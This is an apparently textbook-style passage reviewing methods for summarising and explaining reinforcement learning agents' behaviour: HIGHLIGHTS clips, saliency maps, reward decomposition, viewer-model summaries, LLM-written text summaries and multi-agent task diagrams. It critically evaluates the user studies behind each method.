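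The interquartile mean suits comparisons of training methods, but by design it excludes the worst quarter of the results, which someone needs to see when deciding whether an agent is safe. For safety-critical tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting the worst case and the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose one car causes damage of 10 in each of 100 episodes, while another causes none in 95 episodes and 200 in each of the other five. Both average 10 overall, but over the worst 5 per cent of episodes the first averages 10 and the second 200.

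A success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. The difference is too small to say which is better. But one policy usually failed by not grasping the bar or by dropping it, while the other picked it up every time and failed only when putting it on the tray. Five successes from each policy would all have ended with the bar on the tray, and the success rates alone would have made the policies look interchangeable. The researchers recommend publishing how often each type of failure occurred, together with images or video.

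## How explainability research builds on highlights

Neither clips of an agent's behaviour nor its success rate explains its choices, so some researchers have added explanations to highlights. Others still produce short summaries but choose the contents differently or use text instead of video. Little of this research compares agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers 29 works on policy summaries, and only two of them compare agents directly.

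### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's choice. To make a map, their method starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the neural network. It divides that number among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The shares $R$ in every layer $l$ add up to the same Q-value:

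$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j R^{\,l}_j = \sum_i R^{\,\text{pixels}}_i.$$

Suppose a neuron has a share of 10, and two neurons in the layer before it contributed 3 and 1 to its output. Dividing the share in proportion gives them 7.5 and 2.5. A neuron that lowered the output gets nothing.

In Pac-Man, this proportional rule coloured nearly every object on the screen. For the middle layers of the network, Huber and colleagues therefore gave the whole share to the largest contributor, so the first neuron in the example would get all 10. The resulting maps concentrate on the area around Pac-Man.

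To check that the maps reflect what the agent has learned, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps changed, as they should, but too little when only the last layers were random. Those layers turn image features into a value for each action, so the maps can show which part of the screen matters to the agent but are poor at showing why it went left rather than right.

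Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw random clips. One group of each kind also saw the maps overlaid in green on the video. All participants judged the three Pac-Man agents described earlier, which had learned from different rewards.

Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pellets. They then chose between the agents in each pair, as in Amir and Amir's experiments. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score.

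| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Average score for picking important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better than people who saw random clips, both at choosing agents (p = 0.014) and at picking objects (p = 0.008). With maps, the advantage in picking objects was larger (p = 0.00003), but the advantage in choosing agents was not significant (p = 0.18). These results were the first evidence that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also works for agents built on deep neural networks.

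The maps helped much less. Huber and colleagues ran nine tests for a benefit, and none was significant at the 5% level, though two came close. Maps seemed to help people choose between agents when they saw random clips (p = 0.062) and describe the agents' strategies when they saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (p = 0.088). But even if the maps had no effect, about one of the nine tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.1, so these two results are weak evidence.

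With random clips, the maps may have made people worse at picking the important objects, since their average score fell from 1.5 to 0.73. The published test was one-sided, for an improvement, and gave p = 0.965. The opposite test, for harm, would give p of about 0.04 on the same data. Nobody predicted this result, so it needs a second experiment before anyone relies on it.

The improvement in the written descriptions also depends on how Huber and colleagues scored them. Participants earned a point for writing that the agent concentrated on Pac-Man's surroundings, where the maps put most of the green. Such remarks account for most of the improvement. They are correct, but a viewer can make them by looking at the colour, without working out how the agent uses the information. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips instead helped participants recognise each agent's goal.

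Most participants hardly used the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers in the first task mentioned the maps' green areas, and even fewer did in the second. The areas were small and moved with the video, and one participant wanted them "bigger or more prominent".

The maps were also easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people admired an agent whose attention was spread across the screen because they thought it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned which information mattered. People with some training in AI may have read the maps better. Among those with such training who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the four with maps got an average of 2.5 of the three comparisons right, and the five without maps got 1.6. These groups are far too small to confirm this, but Huber and colleagues suggest that raw maps may be more useful to developers looking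 for faults than to the public.

### Splitting a Q-value by source of reward

A saliency map shows where the agent's information comes from but not what the agent expects to gain. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* replaces the maps with *reward decomposition*, which shows how much of a Q-value comes from each source of reward. The network learns a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each source $c$, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

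$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a driving agent earns rewards for going fast, for being in the right lane and for changing lanes, and has to choose between two actions:

| | From speed | From the right lane | From changing lanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Move right | 15 | 30 | 8 | 53 |

The totals show only that accelerating is slightly better, while the parts show that it gains 25 points for speed but loses 20 for the right lane and 3 for changing lanes. If the agent gave no weight to the right lane, the totals could be the same, but the reason for accelerating would be different.

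Because the agent chooses its actions by adding up these numbers, they accurately explain the choice, whereas a saliency map is computed after training and may not match how the network reaches its decision. The numbers can still mispredict future rewards, as any Q-value can. The agent also has to learn them separately from the start of training, so a buyer can't add reward decomposition to an agent that is already trained. The researchers checked that splitting the reward did not make their highway agent perform noticeably worse.

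They tested the combination in two experiments, with 127 people judging four highway agents and 159 judging three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw either the states that HIGHLIGHTS selected or random ones, with or without bar charts of the separate Q-values. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and the right lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

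Bar charts are hard to follow in a moving video, so the groups with charts saw a single still image from each clip, while the groups without charts watched the clips as videos. The combined explanation therefore showed the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected, but not what happened just before and after them.

In both experiments, people with charts identified the agents' priorities better than people without them, whether the states were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random (p between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, p < 0.001 in Pac-Man). Among the groups that watched videos, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random selection in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway, perhaps because the highway gives agents few chances to behave differently. Among people with charts, the two selection methods did not differ significantly.

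The researchers acknowledge that the question suited the charts very well. A viewer can tell whether an agent gives more weight to speed or to the right lane by comparing two bars in almost any state. In Pac-Man, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the charts show. A question about what the agent would do next might have favoured the videos more.

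The researchers needed the Q-values because the reward settings did not reveal the agents' priorities. One Pac-Man agent had equal weights on every source of reward and earned 1 point for an ordinary pellet, 5 for a power pellet and at least 20 for a ghost. It concentrated on ordinary pellets because the maze contains so many of them, although someone who read only the list of rewards would have expected it to hunt ghosts.

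HIGHLIGHTS may add something to the charts when an agent's preferences are close. The researchers' examples are a highway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Pac-Man agent whose Q-values for eating ghosts were only slightly higher than those for eating pellets. The table shows how often people judged them correctly.

| | Highway agent | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
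| HIGHLIGHTS states with charts | 55% | 31% |
| Random states with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random videos | 18% | 12% |

This is weak evidence for combining the two methods. In the highway example, the first group's 95% interval (41% to 69%) overlaps with the second group's (34% to 54%). The paper reports no significance test for either example. In Pac-Man, the charts added almost nothing to HIGHLIGHTS, and no group did better than the one in three expected from guessing.

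The charts also failed to make people more confident or more satisfied than the videos did, although they led to better answers.

### Choosing states that let a viewer predict the rest

HIGHLIGHTS selects moments where a mistake would be costly. Lage and colleagues select states from which a viewer could work out what the agent does everywhere else. They look for the summary $T$ of $k$ states and actions that maximises

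$$\rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's real policy, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy that a viewer would infer from the summary, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two agree. The new element is $M$, a model of how the viewer reasons. Importance scores need no such model because they depend only on the agent.

Lage and colleagues borrow two models from methods that programs use to learn from demonstrations. In *imitation learning*, the viewer looks for similar examples and copies the action. Suppose a summary shows one patient who received a drug and another who did not. A new patient has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. If the drug counts as 1 and no drug as 0, the weighted average is

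$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.8,$$

which is above 0.5, so the viewer predicts the drug. The full model also takes account of similarities among the patients who are not in the summary. To build a summary for this viewer, the algorithm adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the viewer first infers what the agent wants and then works out how it would get it. Suppose an agent moves over coloured tiles and each colour has an unknown value $w$. Going left would take it over two blue tiles and one grey one, and going right over three grey ones. If the agent goes left, the viewer can conclude that

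$$2w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{grey}} \ge 3w_{\text{grey}}, \quad\text{so}\quad w_{\text{blue}} \ge w_{\text{grey}}.$$

Each example in the summary adds an inequality of this kind. The algorithm picks the examples that together rule out as many wrong sets of values as possible. (The full method also makes tiles further along the path count for less.)

These summaries can differ greatly from highlights. Once the viewer knows that the agent prefers blue to grey, a second example of that preference doesn't help them infer the agent's goal, even if it comes from a state of high importance. HIGHLIGHTS could still include both examples. Conversely, a state with an importance near zero might be the only one that shows how the agent ranks two other colours.

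A summary chosen to help viewers make as many correct predictions as possible can also leave out emergencies. If a car keeps its lane in 95 of 100 situations and brakes hard in the other five, a viewer who assumes that it always keeps its lane is right 95% of the time, so a small summary might not show any braking. HIGHLIGHTS would probably show the braking, but a viewer who saw nothing else would predict an ordinary journey poorly.

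Lage and colleagues also measured how much reward a policy inferred from the summary would earn compared with the real one. In the HIV simulator, one type of summary led the imitation model to predict many actions wrongly, yet the inferred policy earned nearly as much as the real one, so most of those errors must have had little effect on reward. The loss of reward is the better measure for a viewer who cares about the consequences.

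#### When the model of the viewer is wrong

A summary made for one kind of viewer can be nearly useless to another. The table shows how accurately the two models answered the questions that Lage and colleagues later asked people.

| Summary made for | Model that reads it | HIV simulator | Coloured tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 67% | 78% |
| Imitation | Goal inference | 33% | 22% |
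| Goal inference | Goal inference | 78% | 100% |
| Goal inference | Imitation | 33% | 11% |
| Guessing | | 25% | 20% |

The researchers chose summaries and questions that show this pattern, so the figures illustrate the problem but exaggerate how regular it is. In broader simulations, which they repeated 75 times in each of three environments, matching the summary to the viewer usually gave the best predictions. But in a small version of Pac-Man, the goal-inference model did about as well with either kind of summary.

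People in the human study reasoned differently in the two environments. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described comparing patients, and only one person described inferring a goal. This would explain why their predictions in that task were more accurate with the summaries made for imitation. With the coloured tiles, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described comparing examples, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Even the people who said they had inferred a goal did no better with the summary made for goal inference.

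Knowing which of the two models a person uses is not enough either, because people may look at features that the model ignores. Some participants in the HIV task compared the shapes of the bar charts representing patients. Others judging the coloured tiles thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. Lage and colleagues suggest adapting the summary to each viewer during use. HIGHLIGHTS avoids the risk of assuming the wrong model, but it leaves viewers to generalise from the clips themselves.

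### Having a language model write the summary

Showing a viewer better examples still leaves the viewer to find the pattern in them. SySLLM, the method of Admoni and colleagues, gives that job to a language model:

1. A set of rules turns everything the agent sees and does into sentences, such as where a key lies and whether the agent turns left.
2. The program records 50 episodes in this form, together with the reward so far.
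3. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, receives the record, a description of the task and a list of things to look for, such as recurring habits, success rates and how far the agent can see.
4. The model writes ten summaries. The program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and keeps the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth because they found that summaries near the average tend to be general and those far from it tend to focus on details.

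A text summary has advantages over five clips because it can draw on all 50 episodes, report an average and describe a habit that no single clip would make obvious. For example, the summary of the short-sighted agent in the key-and-door environment described it as moving forward until it meets an obstacle and following the wall on its right.

In the study described earlier, where most people preferred the text, participants watched two minutes of complete episodes and then rated a text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video on eight questions. The text scored higher on all eight. One question was whether the summary provided insights beyond those of the first video. This question favours text, because a second video of the same agent is bound to seem more repetitive.

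The study detected no difference between the text summaries and the videos in helping people recognise the agents, although the abstract claims that the summaries "match or surpass" the videos at this too. The odds ratios for the three questions were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39. With about 96 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

#### Text about things that did not happen

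An unrepresentative clip can mislead, but it still shows something the agent did. A written summary can also describe behaviour that never occurred. To look for such errors, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video and write their own summaries. Each student judged a subset of six agents, which did not include the agent that moved at random.

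The researchers broke every summary into separate points and counted a match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. If an expert makes seven points and the language model's text matches five of them fully and one partly, the *recall* is 5.5 out of 7, or 0.79. *Precision* is the share of the language model's points that match the expert's. Average recall was 0.81 and average precision 0.82.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented behaviour was rare. But precision was 0.82, so the text lost nearly a fifth of the available credit. None of the three experts accepted one summary's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Some of the other rejected points may have been correct, because the experts saw only two minutes of video while the language model had a record of 50 episodes. For the same reason, the experts could have accepted a general claim that the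 rest of the record contradicted.

The full summary printed in the paper wrongly describes the agent's behaviour "across 70 episodes", when the record contained 50. The 70 probably came from the instructions to the language model, which give it as the maximum number of steps in an episode.

That summary also omits the success rate, which the instructions called for, so it shows how many steps the agent takes when it succeeds but not how often it fails. The agent succeeded in 93% of a larger set of 500 episodes. At that rate, a record of 50 episodes has about a 97% chance ($1 - 0.93^{50}$) of containing at least one failure.

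Statements about reasons are harder to check than numbers. The language model was given the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but not its Q-values or the workings of its network, so any reason it gives is a guess from behaviour. The printed summary suggests that variation in the agent's actions might allow it to "discover and adapt to new optimal paths", but training had finished and the policy no longer changed.

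Participants still valued the reasons given in the text. One wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random in the video and that "the summary explains why". Another believed that the text had revealed the agent's code. These readers mistook a plausible interpretation for knowledge of how the agent worked, and a video would have been less likely to mislead them in this way.

Admoni and colleagues propose attaching a clip to each pattern the language model describes. A viewer could then check that the behaviour happened at least once. But to check a word like "frequently" or "consistently", the viewer would also need a count over all episodes. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 Turbo, but this study did not test any.

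### Summaries for teams of agents

Highlights of single agents work less well for teams, where much of what matters is who helps whom and in what order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the behaviour of teams whose agents each act on their own limited view. For each episode, they draw a diagram of the tasks the team completed, label each task with the agents that did it, and add an arrow wherever one task had to come before another.

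Suppose one robot puts out a fire and another clears some rubble, and then they lift a victim together. The diagram has arrows from both the fire and the rubble to the victim, but none between the fire and the rubble, because neither robot's record shows which came first. Clips of the two robots would show their separate jobs, but the viewer would have to work out the plan.

A fixed procedure builds the diagram from the agents' records, so the diagram can't contain an invented task. Boggess and colleagues prove that, for a single episode, the diagram preserves the order of every agent's tasks and omits none. They also generate sentences that answer questions about the team. If the records don't establish the order of two tasks, the sentence uses "may", as in "task B *may* need to be completed".

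Twenty people used the summaries to answer questions such as which robots could complete a task and whether one task always came before another. They saw tables and lists of rules based on the diagrams, rather than the diagrams themselves, along with the three most common plans from 100 episodes and how often each occurred. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each agent (p ≤ 0.01). But they rated the summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

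The comparison did not include highlights, so the result doesn't show that diagrams are better than clips. The study also had few participants, mostly young people recruited through university mailing lists.

Reporting how often each plan occurs adds information that highlights lack, but it works only when plans repeat. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams. No plan was more common than any other, and showing three would cover only 3% of the episodes. For a team like this, whoever makes the summary has to choose a few episodes to show, as with highlights.
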